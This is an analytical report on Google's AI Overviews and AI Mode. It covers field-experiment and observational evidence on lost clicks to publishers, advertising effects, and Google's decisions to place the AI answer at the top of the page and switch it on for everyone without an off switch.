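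These results are good for Hilton and Etsy, but their effect on Google is less clear. An advertiser that gets more clicks for less money pays Google less unless it spends the savings on more adverts. Advertisers have usually done so when search adverts were profitable, which is why Google wants them to succeed. The examples also concern tools for buying adverts, which advertisers can use on pages with no AI answer.

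Schindler's stronger argument was that Google can now use Gemini to work out what people want, and so show adverts on long, complex searches that used to be hard to earn money from. He saw room for the share of searches with adverts to rise above 20%. AI answers also encourage people to type such searches, so Google would gain both from showing adverts on more of them and from there being more of them. If adverts appeared on 22% of searches instead of 20%, and each of those searches earned as much as before, revenue would rise by a tenth. The added searches would probably earn less than the existing ones, because the most valuable searches already have adverts.

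Advertisers have to decide whether clicks from exploratory questions are worth buying. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) explains how they can protect their budgets as AI Mode moves searches towards the early stages of shopping, and recommends testing the new advert placements to see whether they are profitable. This is hard to measure because a person who sees an advert for a heat pump in AI Mode in October may buy one in March after a dozen other searches, and the advertiser has to guess how much credit the first advert deserves. If most advertisers decide it deserves little, they will bid less for those clicks, and AI Mode will go on earning less than ordinary search however many adverts Google puts in it.

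## What do people do differently when an AI answer is shown?

People open other websites less often when Google shows them an AI Overview. The best estimate is about 40% fewer clicks per search, from a field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal (Indian School of Business) and Ananya Sen (Carnegie Mellon University). Earlier researchers mostly compared searches with an AI Overview to searches without one. But Google chooses which queries get one, and people may click less on those queries anyway. For example, someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not have planned to read a whole page about it. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by hiding AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group of people.

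### How the experiment worked

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe a Chrome extension they wrote that recorded people's searches, the results pages they saw and the links they opened. It could also alter a results page as it loaded.

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser and a desktop computer for more than surveys. The extension then checked their browsing history to confirm that they had visited Google at least 10 times and opened at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study, according to PPC Land. The researchers also left out 19 people whom Google pays to rate its search results, since they were unlikely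 to search like ordinary users.

A computer assigned each participant to a group at random. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026, and earned a bonus for keeping the extension installed. They answered a survey after receiving the bonus, so they had no reason to try to please the researchers in their answers.

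The extension still recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview to someone in the second group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one. AI Overviews appeared on 43% of the control group's searches and would have appeared on 41% of the second group's.

More than 95% of people in both groups said afterwards that they had seen no change to Google or were not sure. Radsch (2026), who discussed the paper at a webinar, reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Sen said only one participant guessed the study was about AI Overviews. Participants are therefore very unlikely to have changed their behaviour because they knew what the researchers were looking for.

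### Fewer people click at all

The control group and the group without AI Overviews together made 70,132 searches. The table gives averages per search from the April 2026 draft.

| Per search | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden | Control group, no AI Overview due | Other group, no AI Overview due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
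| Clicks to other Google pages | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Clicks on adverts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When an AI Overview appeared, people made 38% fewer clicks to other websites, and zero-click searches were a third more common. The two columns on the right show pages that had no AI Overview, where the extension changed nothing. The two groups behaved almost identically on those pages. If the group without AI Overviews had simply been more inclined to click, it would have clicked more there too.

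AI Overviews mainly affected whether people clicked at all. Among searches that led to at least one click, people opened about 1.35 websites on average, with or without the AI answer. So some people read the answer and stopped, while those who wanted to look further did so as before.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, and the results changed little. According to PPC Land, the new version covers 68,089 searches, in which people clicked an average of 0.37 times per search with an AI Overview and 0.62 times without one, a drop of 39.8%. The share of zero-click searches was 73% with an AI Overview and 54% without one.

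The revision also reports results from after the first two weeks, when the researchers swapped the groups. About 60% of participants had kept the extension. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, people who began to see AI Overviews clicked less than before, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. This strongly supports the main finding, because the same people changed their behaviour when the page changed.

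The loss of clicks falls almost entirely on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. AI Overviews appeared on 53% of these, and removing them added 0.26 clicks per search. They appeared on only 15% of navigational searches and 6% of transactional ones, in which people are ready to buy. The researchers found no clear effect on either type, but they had far fewer of these searches to study.

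Across all searches, the loss of clicks is smaller than 40%, because most results pages have no AI Overview. Based on the April figures, 100 searches led to about 52 clicks to other websites, and would have led to about 62 if Google had shown no AI Overviews. That is a fall of roughly 16%, and it would grow if Google showed them more often.

Removing AI Overviews added 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. The gain was also larger among those who had said at the start that they were comfortable with AI tools. Sex, race and trust in AI-generated information made no clear difference, so comfort with AI tools seems to have mattered more than trust.

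### How few people follow the links inside the answer

The 0.38 clicks include clicks on links inside the AI Overview. Those links received only 7% or 8% of the clicks on pages with an AI Overview, or about one click in every 35 to 40 searches. The visitors that AI Overviews send to the websites they cite replace only a small part of the traffic that the answers take away.

Some websites may get far more clicks from AI answers than average. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a site that opted out of those features to see how many clicks it lost. The 21% estimate covers AI Mode as well as AI Overviews, and a site that AI answers cite often will get more clicks from them than one they don't cite.

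### Where the answer stands on the page

Google put the AI Overview above all the organic results on more than 80% of the searches that had one. When it was at the top, people made 0.32 clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.60 when a browser extension hid it. When it was lower on the page, they made 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 with it hidden. The drop in clicks therefore came almost entirely from answers at the top of the page.

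The highest organic results lost the most clicks. Where an AI Overview would have taken the top position, hiding it raised clicks on the first organic result from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. Clicks on the second and third results also roughly doubled, from much lower levels.

The experiment cannot show whether moving the answer down the page would give publishers their visitors back, because Google chose the position of each AI Overview and the researchers did not vary it. Google may place the answer lower when people want a link, as in a search for a particular shop, and people might ignore the answer on such a page wherever it appeared. When the answer was absent, people clicked almost as often on pages where it would have been high as on pages where it would have been lower, so the searches were not wildly different. Still, only an experiment that moved the same answers up and down at random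 could measure the effect of position.

### Whether the lost clicks were worth having

If AI Overviews mostly remove poor clicks, as Google claims, the extra clicks in the group without AI Overviews should have lowered that group's average click quality.

Search Engine Journal reports that roughly 18% of website visits ended within ten seconds, whether or not the search showed an AI Overview. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and people spent about as long on the websites they visited. The share of very short visits would be higher without an AI Overview if the extra clicks were often wasted. For example, suppose 100 searches lead to 37 clicks with an AI Overview and 62 without one. If half of the extra 25 visits ended within ten seconds, and 18% of the other 37 did, the share of very short visits without an AI Overview would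 be about 31%.

The measure of how often people return to the results page is close to Google's definition of a quality click. On this evidence, the clicks that AI Overviews prevent are about as good as the ones that remain.

Google could still be measuring something else. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told the podcaster Seufert that the extension could not track whether people went on to buy anything. The researchers also recorded too few clicks on links inside AI Overviews to judge them separately, and some of Google's claims are about those clicks. A shop might find that visitors from AI Overviews buy more, even if visitors in general don't stay longer.

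### The number of searches and the clicks on adverts

For both of these, the researchers found no change, but neither result is as firm as the result for clicks.

People in the control group made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, and people without AI Overviews made about five fewer. The margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to about 12 more, so the difference could easily be chance. Google claims that AI Overviews increase searches by over 10% for certain types of query, which made up about 42% of searches in the experiment. If Google is right, hiding the answers should have reduced each person's total by about four searches, so the result is consistent with both Google's claim and no effect.

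Extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks, however. Agarwal and Sen also totaled each person's clicks over the two weeks, including those from any additional searches. On searches that had an AI Overview, or would have had one, people in the control group, who saw the answers, made about 16 clicks each to other websites, while people without the answers made about 23.5. The margin of error on that gap is about four clicks either way.

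The effect on adverts is harder to measure. In searches that triggered an AI Overview, people clicked on an advert about twice in every 100 searches, whether the answer was shown or hidden. The April draft covers about 29,400 such searches, so the comparison rests on roughly 600 clicks in total. If AI Overviews cut clicks on adverts by a tenth, one group would have made about 30 fewer than the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a loss that would matter a great deal to Google.

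The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the rate at which people clicked on adverts fell 68% between June 2024 and September 2025 on its clients' queries with AI Overviews, as PPC Land reports. If the answers had caused most of that fall, people in the experiment would have clicked on far more adverts once the answers were removed, but they did not. Something else that changed over those 15 months probably explains much of the fall.

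### Why nobody missed the answers

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information they found and how easy it was to find. Both groups averaged about 4 out of 5 on each question, although the group that lost AI Overviews had to open more websites.

Agarwal's explanation, in the interview with Seufert, is that people focus on whatever is at the top. They read an AI Overview if one is there and have no need to click, but if a link is there instead, they open it and are just as happy. On this view, people find the AI answer useful when it appears, but not useful enough to look for it when it doesn't.

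Agarwal also warned that the survey might have missed a small gain in convenience, since participants answered at the end of the two weeks and not after each search. If each of the 40 or so AI Overviews a person saw had saved 20 seconds, the total would be about 13 minutes. Few people would remember that, let alone give a higher score out of five for it. The survey could detect large changes, though, since the AI Mode group gave much lower scores.

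*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of a search engine with AI answers, had people rate the answer out of five after each query, while they still remembered it. That method would catch small gains in satisfaction, but people rated only the answer, and nobody rated the same search without an AI answer. The ideal study would ask for a rating after each search and hide the AI answer from half the people.

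Time would be a better measure of convenience than memory. Agarwal and Sen registered their plans for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* in January 2026, and their main outcomes included how long people spent on the results page and how far they scrolled. The April draft reports neither, and the analyses they added in June cover click quality, the swap of the groups and types of query. Until they publish those times, we can't tell from this experiment whether AI Overviews make searching faster, the main benefit Google promises.

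A second team has reached a similar result. According to the title of an August 2026 paper by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, experimental evidence shows that AI in search reduces referrals to publishers "without improving user experience" (discussed in Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research*).

### The group that had to use AI Mode

In the AI Mode group, scores for satisfaction and information quality averaged 2.9 out of 5, more than a point below the control group's, and the score for ease of finding information was 3.2. AI Mode also led to fewer clicks to other websites, with 0.36 per search across all searches, compared with 0.52 in the control group and 0.64 in the group without AI Overviews. The share of zero-click searches was 70% with AI Mode, 60% in the control group and 50% without AI Overviews.

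Agarwal and Sen call these results exploratory because many people dropped out. The researchers counted people as dropouts if they uninstalled the extension or installed a rival one that adds "udm=14" to the address of a Google search, which brings up a plain page of web links. Far more people dropped out of this group than out of the other two, which had similar numbers of dropouts.

Random assignment makes groups comparable only while people stay in them. Those who used AI Mode for the full two weeks probably liked it more than those who left, so the average score would probably have been below 2.9 if everyone assigned to it had stayed. How the dropouts affected the click results is harder to guess. They may have been the people who most wanted to visit websites, in which case losing them would make AI Mode look worse for publishers than it is.

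A conversation in AI Mode can contain several questions, but the researchers counted each conversation as one search and included every click in it. This could only raise the number of clicks per search, and AI Mode still had the fewest.

The low scores are weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode, because the extension sent every search there, including searches for a bank's login page, where a conversation is a nuisance. Someone who taps the AI Mode tab to compare heat pumps may be happy with it. But the scores suggest that many people would object if Google replaced the ordinary results page with AI Mode for all searches.

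### Visits to Wikipedia after the American launch

The experiment covers about a thousand people for two weeks. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used a much larger dataset, the visits that search engines sent to Wikipedia between December 2023 and December 2024. They could not assign people at random, so they relied on the order in which Google launched AI Overviews. Americans got them by default in May 2024, while Germany and France did not have them during the study.

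About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Germany and France. If AI Overviews keep people away from Wikipedia, visits to English articles should have fallen more after May 2024 than visits to the same articles in German or French. To make this comparison, called a difference-in-differences design, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched 499,927 articles in English and German and 530,873 in English and French.

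Visits fell in every language, which is why the comparison is necessary.

| Average monthly visits from search engines per article | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Change | −15.7% | −10.8% |

If visits to the English articles had followed the same trend as visits to the German ones, the English articles would have received about 3,764 visits a month. They received 3,559, or 5.45% fewer. The same calculation with the French articles gives a 4.82% fall. On average, that is about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia every month, even though Wikipedia is one of the sources AI answers cite most often.

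The method works only if the editions would have kept moving in step without AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else may have changed at the same time. If English speakers took to ChatGPT faster than Germans did, for example, the fall would look the same. Among other checks, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a false launch date of March 2024 and, as expected, found no significant effect. They also found that the result would become uncertain if the editions had drifted apart for other reasons by 40% of the largest movement seen before the launch for German, or 35% for French. That is a fairly thin margin, because a drift smaller than one that had already happened would put the result in doubt.

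The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. Compared with Japanese articles, over the shorter period before AI Overviews reached Japan, the fall was 16.5%. The researchers use this figure only to support the direction of the effect, because Japanese readers differ more from English-speaking ones. So the evidence that English Wikipedia lost visitors is reasonably good, but the exact figure of 5% is much less certain.

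### What a panel of 900 Americans clicked on

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Pew first published the results in July 2025. The participants came from a panel recruited by postal address, so they resemble the adult population more closely than volunteers from a paid research website do.

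About 18% of the panel's searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of their visits to results pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to the others. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

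The researchers only observed people, so they don't claim that AI Overviews caused these differences. The gap in clicks remained after they adjusted for the query's length and wording and each person's own habits. The field experiment is another way to judge how misleading such a comparison can be. In its control group, people made about 40% fewer clicks on pages with an AI Overview than on pages without one (0.38 versus 0.63). The true effect, measured by random assignment, was a 38% reduction. So in early 2026 the simple comparison would have been almost right. It may have been less reliable in March 2025, when Google showed AI Overviews for a much narrower range of queries.

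In the panel study, the researchers did not see the pages that people saw in March. They reran the searches in April and checked whether an AI Overview appeared. Google changes its results often, so they probably counted some March pages as having an AI Overview when they had none, and others as having none when they had one. Such mistakes tend to make the gap between the two kinds of page look smaller than it was.

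### Why the figures differ

| Researchers | What they compared | Period | Fall in clicks or visits with AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Random groups, on searches that triggered an AI Overview | January to February 2026 | 38% (39.8% in the revised version) |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages with and without an AI Overview | March 2025 | 47% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | English Wikipedia with German and French, all visits from search | December 2023 to December 2024 | About 5% |

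The Wikipedia figure is small mainly because most of the visits it counts had nothing to do with AI Overviews. If search traffic resembles Wikipedia's traffic as a whole, about 40 of every 100 visits that search engines sent to English Wikipedia came from the United States. Given Google's market share, about 36 of those came through Google. If a third of those 36 came from searches that now had an AI Overview, 12 visits were at risk. A 40% drop in clicks would remove about five of them, which matches the fall that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found.

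The one-third figure may be too high for 2024, when AI Overviews were rarer, though people who go on to Wikipedia usually have the kind of question that triggers them. Google also brought the feature to Britain and India that August, and both countries have many readers of English Wikipedia. The arithmetic shows only that the two results could both be right.

The gap may also arise because the studies compare the AI Overview with different pages. In the experiment, the extension hid the AI Overview and moved the links up. When Google has no AI Overview to show, it sometimes puts a featured snippet there, which also answers some questions without a click. The experiment's comparison page may therefore send publishers more clicks than the page Google would otherwise have shown. The Wikipedia study compares the AI Overview with what Google actually showed before.

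The effect also differs between websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that the discussion site Reddit had more comments and more commenters after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit rarely ranks at the top of the organic results, but AI Overviews often cite it, so it had less traffic to lose than Wikipedia and more to gain.

The panel study and the experiment agree fairly well on how much clicking falls but not on how often people click. Chapekis and colleagues looked only at what a person did immediately after each visit to a results page, so someone who went back and opened a second link counted as making two visits. They also matched clicks to links collected weeks later, so they missed clicks on links that had since disappeared. Agarwal and Sen recorded every click as it happened and chose people who browsed a lot. The panel study counted only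 the first three sources in the AI Overview, which partly explains why it found clicks on Overview links in 1% of visits when the experiment found nearly 3%.

### Google's objections and the experiment's limits

Google called the Pew study's methodology flawed and its set of queries "skewed", according to PPC Land. Press Gazette reports that Google made a similar complaint about a British study that used keywords from news stories, saying those searches did not represent all the queries that bring people to news websites.

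This objection is fair against studies that choose their own keywords. It has little force against the field experiment, in which participants typed whatever they liked and the researchers compared the same kinds of search in both groups. Google also argues more broadly that AI features lead people to ask more questions, which gives websites more chances to appear. The totals for each person account for this, at least over two weeks, because they include the clicks from every search.

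A stronger criticism is that the participants were all active desktop users in the United States who take part in research for money. Most people search on their phones, where an AI Overview fills more of the screen, and Radsch expects the loss of clicks there to be worse. That is plausible, but phone users may have been less inclined to open websites to begin with, which would leave fewer clicks to lose.

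Two weeks is also a short time to learn new habits. Sen told Seufert that the effect could shrink or grow. People might get used to AI Overviews and scroll past the ones they do not need, and publishers would recover some of their visitors. Or Google might move more searches into AI Mode, where people in the experiment clicked least.

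## Why is the answer at the top, and switched on for everyone?

Google put AI Overviews above the organic results and switched them on for every user. These were separate decisions, since it could have shown the answer at the top only to people who asked for it, or shown it to everybody further down the page. Fear of ChatGPT explains why Google wanted AI answers in search, but not why it put them at the top or switched them on for everyone.

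### Four places for an answer

Search companies have tried four positions for an AI answer. Google puts most AI Overviews at the top of the page and some lower among the results. Microsoft's new Bing launched in 2023 with a summary in a panel to the right of the links. Google gave AI Mode a separate tab.

| Position | Who sees the answer | On a phone | If the answer is slow to load |
|---|---|---|---|
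| Top of the page | Almost everyone who makes the search | It can fill most of the first screen | It pushes the links down when it arrives, unless the page keeps a space for it |
| Side panel | Desktop users who look to the right | There is no second column, so it has to go above or below the links | The links stay where they are |
| Lower among the results | People who scroll | People have to scroll further to reach it | Only the results beneath it move |
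| Separate tab | People who choose the tab | Much the same as on a desktop | Only people who asked for an answer have to wait |

One argument for putting the answer at the top is that search engines rank the most useful result first, so a combined answer belongs above the ordinary results if it is more useful than any single page. People also pay most attention to whatever comes first, and in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment almost all the lost clicks came from answers at the top.

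Whether the top is the best place for users depends on how often the answer is all they need. Suppose it is all they need in a share *p* of searches, and that putting it first saves those users *T* seconds, while everyone else loses *s* seconds scrolling past it.

average time saved per search = p × T − (1 − p) × s

Suppose scrolling past the answer takes three seconds. If people would otherwise have to open a website, the answer might save them 30 seconds, and putting it at the top saves time overall as long as it satisfies more than one search in 11. But if the answer would otherwise sit just below the third link, where people could reach it in about five seconds, it has to satisfy more than three searches in eight. These timings are invented, and the calculation leaves out wrong answers and the websites that lose visitors. Still, it explains why a company might defend the top position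 by comparing it with a page that has no answer, while a critic compares it with a page that has the answer lower down.

### Small screens, slow answers and hidden text

Phones rule out the side panel, one of the four possible positions for the answer. A side panel works on a desktop computer because the right side of the page is often empty, and Microsoft launched its version on desktop first. A phone has a single column, so the answer must go above, below or between the links. Most people search on phones, and a company that wants one design for both devices will tend to choose one that fits phones.

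Putting the answer at the top can slow the page down. An engine can fetch a list of links in a fraction of a second, but a language model writes its text piece by piece. The engine can make everyone wait for the answer, show the links first and let them move down the page when the answer arrives, or leave a gap for it. Xu and colleagues programmed their software to wait until a results page had been inactive for half a second before looking for an AI Overview, a sensible precaution when parts of a page may load late. Faster models have reduced the delay in generating answers since 2023.

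Cutting off long answers behind a "Show more" button keeps the first links closer to the top, but readers who don't click it see only the opening sentences. Someone who asks about heat pumps may read that they are usually cheap to run and miss the warning about poorly insulated houses. Showing the full text would fix that but push the links further down.

Each visible source link makes the box taller, so giving publishers more prominence would mean showing less of the answer or pushing the organic results further down. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has begun to limit Google's freedom over this design by requiring clearer attribution of publishers' content (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*).

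Xu and colleagues found that Google's own adverts sometimes appear above the AI Overview. In those cases, the answer takes space from the organic results, which earn Google nothing, and leaves the most valuable position to the adverts. Putting the answer near the top therefore costs Google less money than it might seem to, although nothing Google has published shows that this was the reason for the layout.

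Google's executives have mostly defended the AI answers and said little about why they appear at the top of the page. In September 2025 Markham Erickson, Google's vice-president for government affairs, told The Verge that people were "increasingly wanting contextual answers and summaries", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. He also said that Google would not abandon links. The publisher of *Rolling Stone* had already sued Google over AI Overviews, so Erickson had a reason to present the change as something users demanded. Even if he was right, Google could offer summaries in a side panel or a tab.

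### Why a separate tab was not enough

A separate tab would have left the ordinary results page as it was. Google has a separate tab for AI Mode, but in 2026 it weakened the separation by leading people there from the AI Overview. Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Search, called the result "one seamless AI Search experience" in a post that the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reproduced. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, said that Google wanted to eliminate the "friction" between the two products, according to techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), a copy of a report from The Verge. She also called the changes a step towards combining "the best of a search engine with the best of AI", as PPC Land reported.

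Google did not make AI Mode the page that every search opens. Many search marketers had feared it would, according to the consultant Marie Haynes, who told PPC Land that Google was "getting close". Google has a reason to be cautious, because people in the field experiment who were sent to AI Mode for every search gave it much lower scores.

For Google, the weakness of a tab is that people have to know it exists and think of using it. Someone who has typed questions into the same box for 20 years has little reason to look for another one. People see an answer at the top of the ordinary page without having to look for it, but only if Google switches it on by default.

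### How a default decides who uses a feature

Few people change a product's default settings. Changing one takes effort and usually brings little benefit. Many people don't know the setting exists, and others take the default as a recommendation from a company that presumably knows its product.

Defaults have a large effect even when much more is at stake than a search. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically but let them opt out. About 86% of those hired after the change took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. Many also kept the contribution rate the company had chosen.

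In his 2024 ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta noted that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only a tiny share elsewhere. Some of the difference may come from people who use Edge because they like Microsoft's products, but they can hardly account for a gap that wide.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people would rather have AI answers and 60 would rather not, and only one in ten of those who dislike the default ever changes it. If the answers are off by default, four people turn them on. If they are on by default, six people turn them off and 94 use them. The feature would look like a failure in the first case and a success in the second, even though people's preferences are the same.

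A default is even stronger when people don't notice it. Xu and colleagues note that people actively choose to use chatbots, but suggest that many who read an AI Overview may not realise that a machine wrote it. They also suggest that less experienced searchers may see more AI Overviews because they are more likely to type a full question. If so, AI answers appear most often to people who are less likely to know how to avoid them.

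### From an opt-in trial to a fixed feature

In about a year, Google's AI answers went from a trial that people had to join to a feature they could not turn off. In March 2024 Google began showing the answers to a small share of American users who had not signed up for the trial. Search Engine Land reported at the time that Google said it wanted to learn what a more general population thought of them. Two months later Google switched them on across the United States.

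Google then replaced the trial, in which people could choose whether to see any AI answers, with a Search Labs experiment called "AI Overviews and more". According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, people who turned on the experiment might see AI Overviews on more of their searches, but turning it off would not disable all of them.

A writer for Android Authority had joined the trial, found the answers easy to ignore and eventually switched them off in Search Labs. When the general launch came, they returned, and he could no longer opt out. He was one of the few people who had told Google what they preferred, and the new default overrode his choice.

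At the launch, Reid wrote that people had already used AI Overviews billions of times in Search Labs, and Google reported higher use and satisfaction in its tests. These were Google's main public reasons for expanding the feature. They are evidence that volunteers liked the answers, but they don't explain why people who had tried the feature and turned it off should get it back.

Google explained why users can't turn off AI Overviews by classifying them as an ordinary part of the page. It told 9to5Google that they were a feature of Search and would appear whenever its systems judged that they might help. Google's help page compares them to its fact panels and states that "features cannot be turned off", according to StartWebTools' *How To Turn Off AI In Google Search*. The comparison fits Google's past practice, since it never offered a switch for fact panels or featured snippets either.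 It is less convincing about content, because Google's model writes the AI Overview, and people may reasonably want a choice about generated text that they never wanted about a picture in a fact panel.

### The product case for switching it on

People cannot ask for something they don't know exists. If Google had kept AI Overviews in Search Labs, most users would never have heard of them, including many who would have liked them. Google didn't ask permission before showing weather forecasts or maps in the results, and few people would probably have looked for a setting to turn those on. This is a strong argument for showing everyone the answers at first, but a much weaker one once people have seen them a few hundred times and can judge for themselves.

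A single version of the page is also simpler to maintain. Each on/off setting doubles the number of versions a company may need to test, so ten settings produce 1,024. If users could switch the AI answer off, designers would have to check that adverts, panels and links worked with and without it. But Google has to do much of that anyway, because it shows no AI answer for a large share of searches.

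Wide use also exposes faults that a trial can miss. Suppose one kind of bad answer turns up once in ten million searches. A trial in which 100,000 people make five searches a day would produce it about once every 20 days, while an engine that handles billions of searches a day would produce hundreds of examples daily. After the embarrassing answers of May 2024, Reid wrote that no amount of testing could match millions of people using the feature for searches nobody had anticipated. The drawback is that members of the public come across the faults while looking for an answer.

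Volunteers like those in Search Labs also make poor test subjects for a general product because they aren't representative of ordinary users. Google's small test in March 2024 avoided that problem without switching the feature on for everyone. A random 1% of traffic is a representative sample, and a company of Google's size can learn a great deal from it.

All four arguments support showing the answers by default, but none is a good reason to deny an off switch to people who have seen the answers and don't want them. If few people change defaults, Google could offer the switch and still keep nearly all of its audience and feedback.

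### The case against the missing switch

People's use of a feature they can't turn off is weak evidence that they like it. Google's count of monthly users would be better evidence if people could turn the AI answers off, because those who kept them would have had a choice. It would still be imperfect, since many indifferent people would leave the answers on out of inertia.

Complaints about AI Overviews are common, but they do not show how many users dislike the feature. CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI to the public, says in its guide *How to* that AI products appearing unasked are one of the complaints it hears most often, and that AI Overviews are by far the most widespread example. People who write to an AI non-profit are not typical users. In the field experiment, participants who lost AI Overviews were as satisfied as those who kept them, which suggests that most people do not feel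 strongly either way. This weakens both the claim that users are demanding the answers and the claim that Google is imposing something most of them hate.

Mistakes are the more serious objection, because a default exposes people to them without their having chosen the risk. Some of the strongest criticism, which concerns children, comes from Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families. It judged the AI features in Google Search not safe enough to be children's default source of answers, and objected that schools and parents could turn off the Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Search. Google told Education Week (2026) that it could not replicate many of the findings and that its own tests had shown better answers. Its spokesman, Davis Thomson, added that parents have controls "to turn Search off", though doing so removes the links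 along with the AI answers.

Critics also argue that an off switch would be easy to build. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, calls an AI-free version "trivially easy" for Google to offer. In CNA's *I don’t want AI in my online search* (2026), an academic considers it technically possible to remove the answers from the page.

Google ran its search engine in France without AI Overviews until July 2026, and it still offers a view of the results that leaves them out, so the cost of building a switch to turn them off cannot be the main obstacle.

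The commercial cost is harder to judge. Judging by the field experiment, Google would probably lose little money this year if a few per cent of users switched the answers off. But those users would no longer see the box beneath an AI Overview, which is one of the main routes into AI Mode. They would also stop getting into the habit of asking Google follow-up questions, a habit Google fears people will form with ChatGPT instead. This is an inference from Google's strategy, and its executives have not given it as a reason.

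### Ways round the answer

Google still had no permanent off switch for AI Overviews in late 2026. In October, Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, described only two workarounds, and at the end of November TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) reported that no setting removed the feature. When AI Overviews reached France, L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) told readers they could and should deactivate it. Given Google's position, that probably meant using one of the methods below.

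Google's official alternative is the Web filter, introduced the same week as the American launch. After searching, the user selects "Web" from the row that also contains images and videos, and the page changes to a plain list of links. According to Consumer Reports, Google sometimes puts the filter inside the "More" menu. The user has to select it again for each search, and it also removes maps, panels and other boxes that a person may want to keep.

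Google offers the filter for one search at a time, but people can make it their default. The address of every filtered page contains the code "udm=14", and a browser can be set to add this code to each search. This only helps people who have heard of the method and are willing to edit their browser's settings. A website called UDM14 also applies the filter to searches that start there.

Browser extensions hide the AI answer and leave the rest of the page alone. CivAI counts about a dozen. They work by recognising the answer's box in the page Google sends, so they can stop working when Google changes the page's structure. Google changes it so often that Xu and colleagues could not rely on any fixed label to find AI Overviews. Google may still generate the hidden answer and pay for it.

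The wording of a search also affects whether an AI Overview appears. Stein said that people would "reliably" see one if they asked a question in natural language, according to techyes, and both academic audits found far fewer on short strings of keywords. Someone who types "heat pump running costs" is less likely to get one than someone who types a full question.

The last option is to use a different search engine. The CMA (2026) has proposed measures to make this easier on Android phones and in Chrome, though these concern the choice of engine, not what appears on the results page. Google's critics and defenders both have an interest in how easily people can change engines. The lack of a way to turn off AI answers is an ordinary product decision if people can easily leave, but that lack matters more if Google's defaults keep them there.

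### All or nothing for schools

In November 2026 a dispute with American schools forced Google to explain its position more fully than before. In August it had turned on the Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its software for setting and marking work. Within weeks the country's two largest school districts announced one-year bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers every pupil using a school device.

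Google responded on 3 November by making AI in its educational apps off by default for pupils' accounts until a school's administrators enabled it, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). But Search would be part of the same package, so a school that declined the AI would lose the search engine too. In a statement that Tangermann quotes, Google said this gave schools "more choice, not less", and that AI Overviews and AI Mode for schools would guide pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. Google presented the change as part of an evolving approach to school controls in its announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026).

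Chris Phillips, Google's vice-president for education, gave this reason in an interview, according to TechSpot: "Search and AI are deeply integrated." According to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*, Google had already announced at that year's I/O conference that "Google Search is now AI Search".

Phillips's statement is true if it refers to all the AI in Google's search engine, including the AI that interprets queries and ranks pages, because no school could remove that without losing the engine. But the schools wanted to remove the written answers, which Google itself leaves off many results pages. The statement would answer the schools only if it referred to those written answers.

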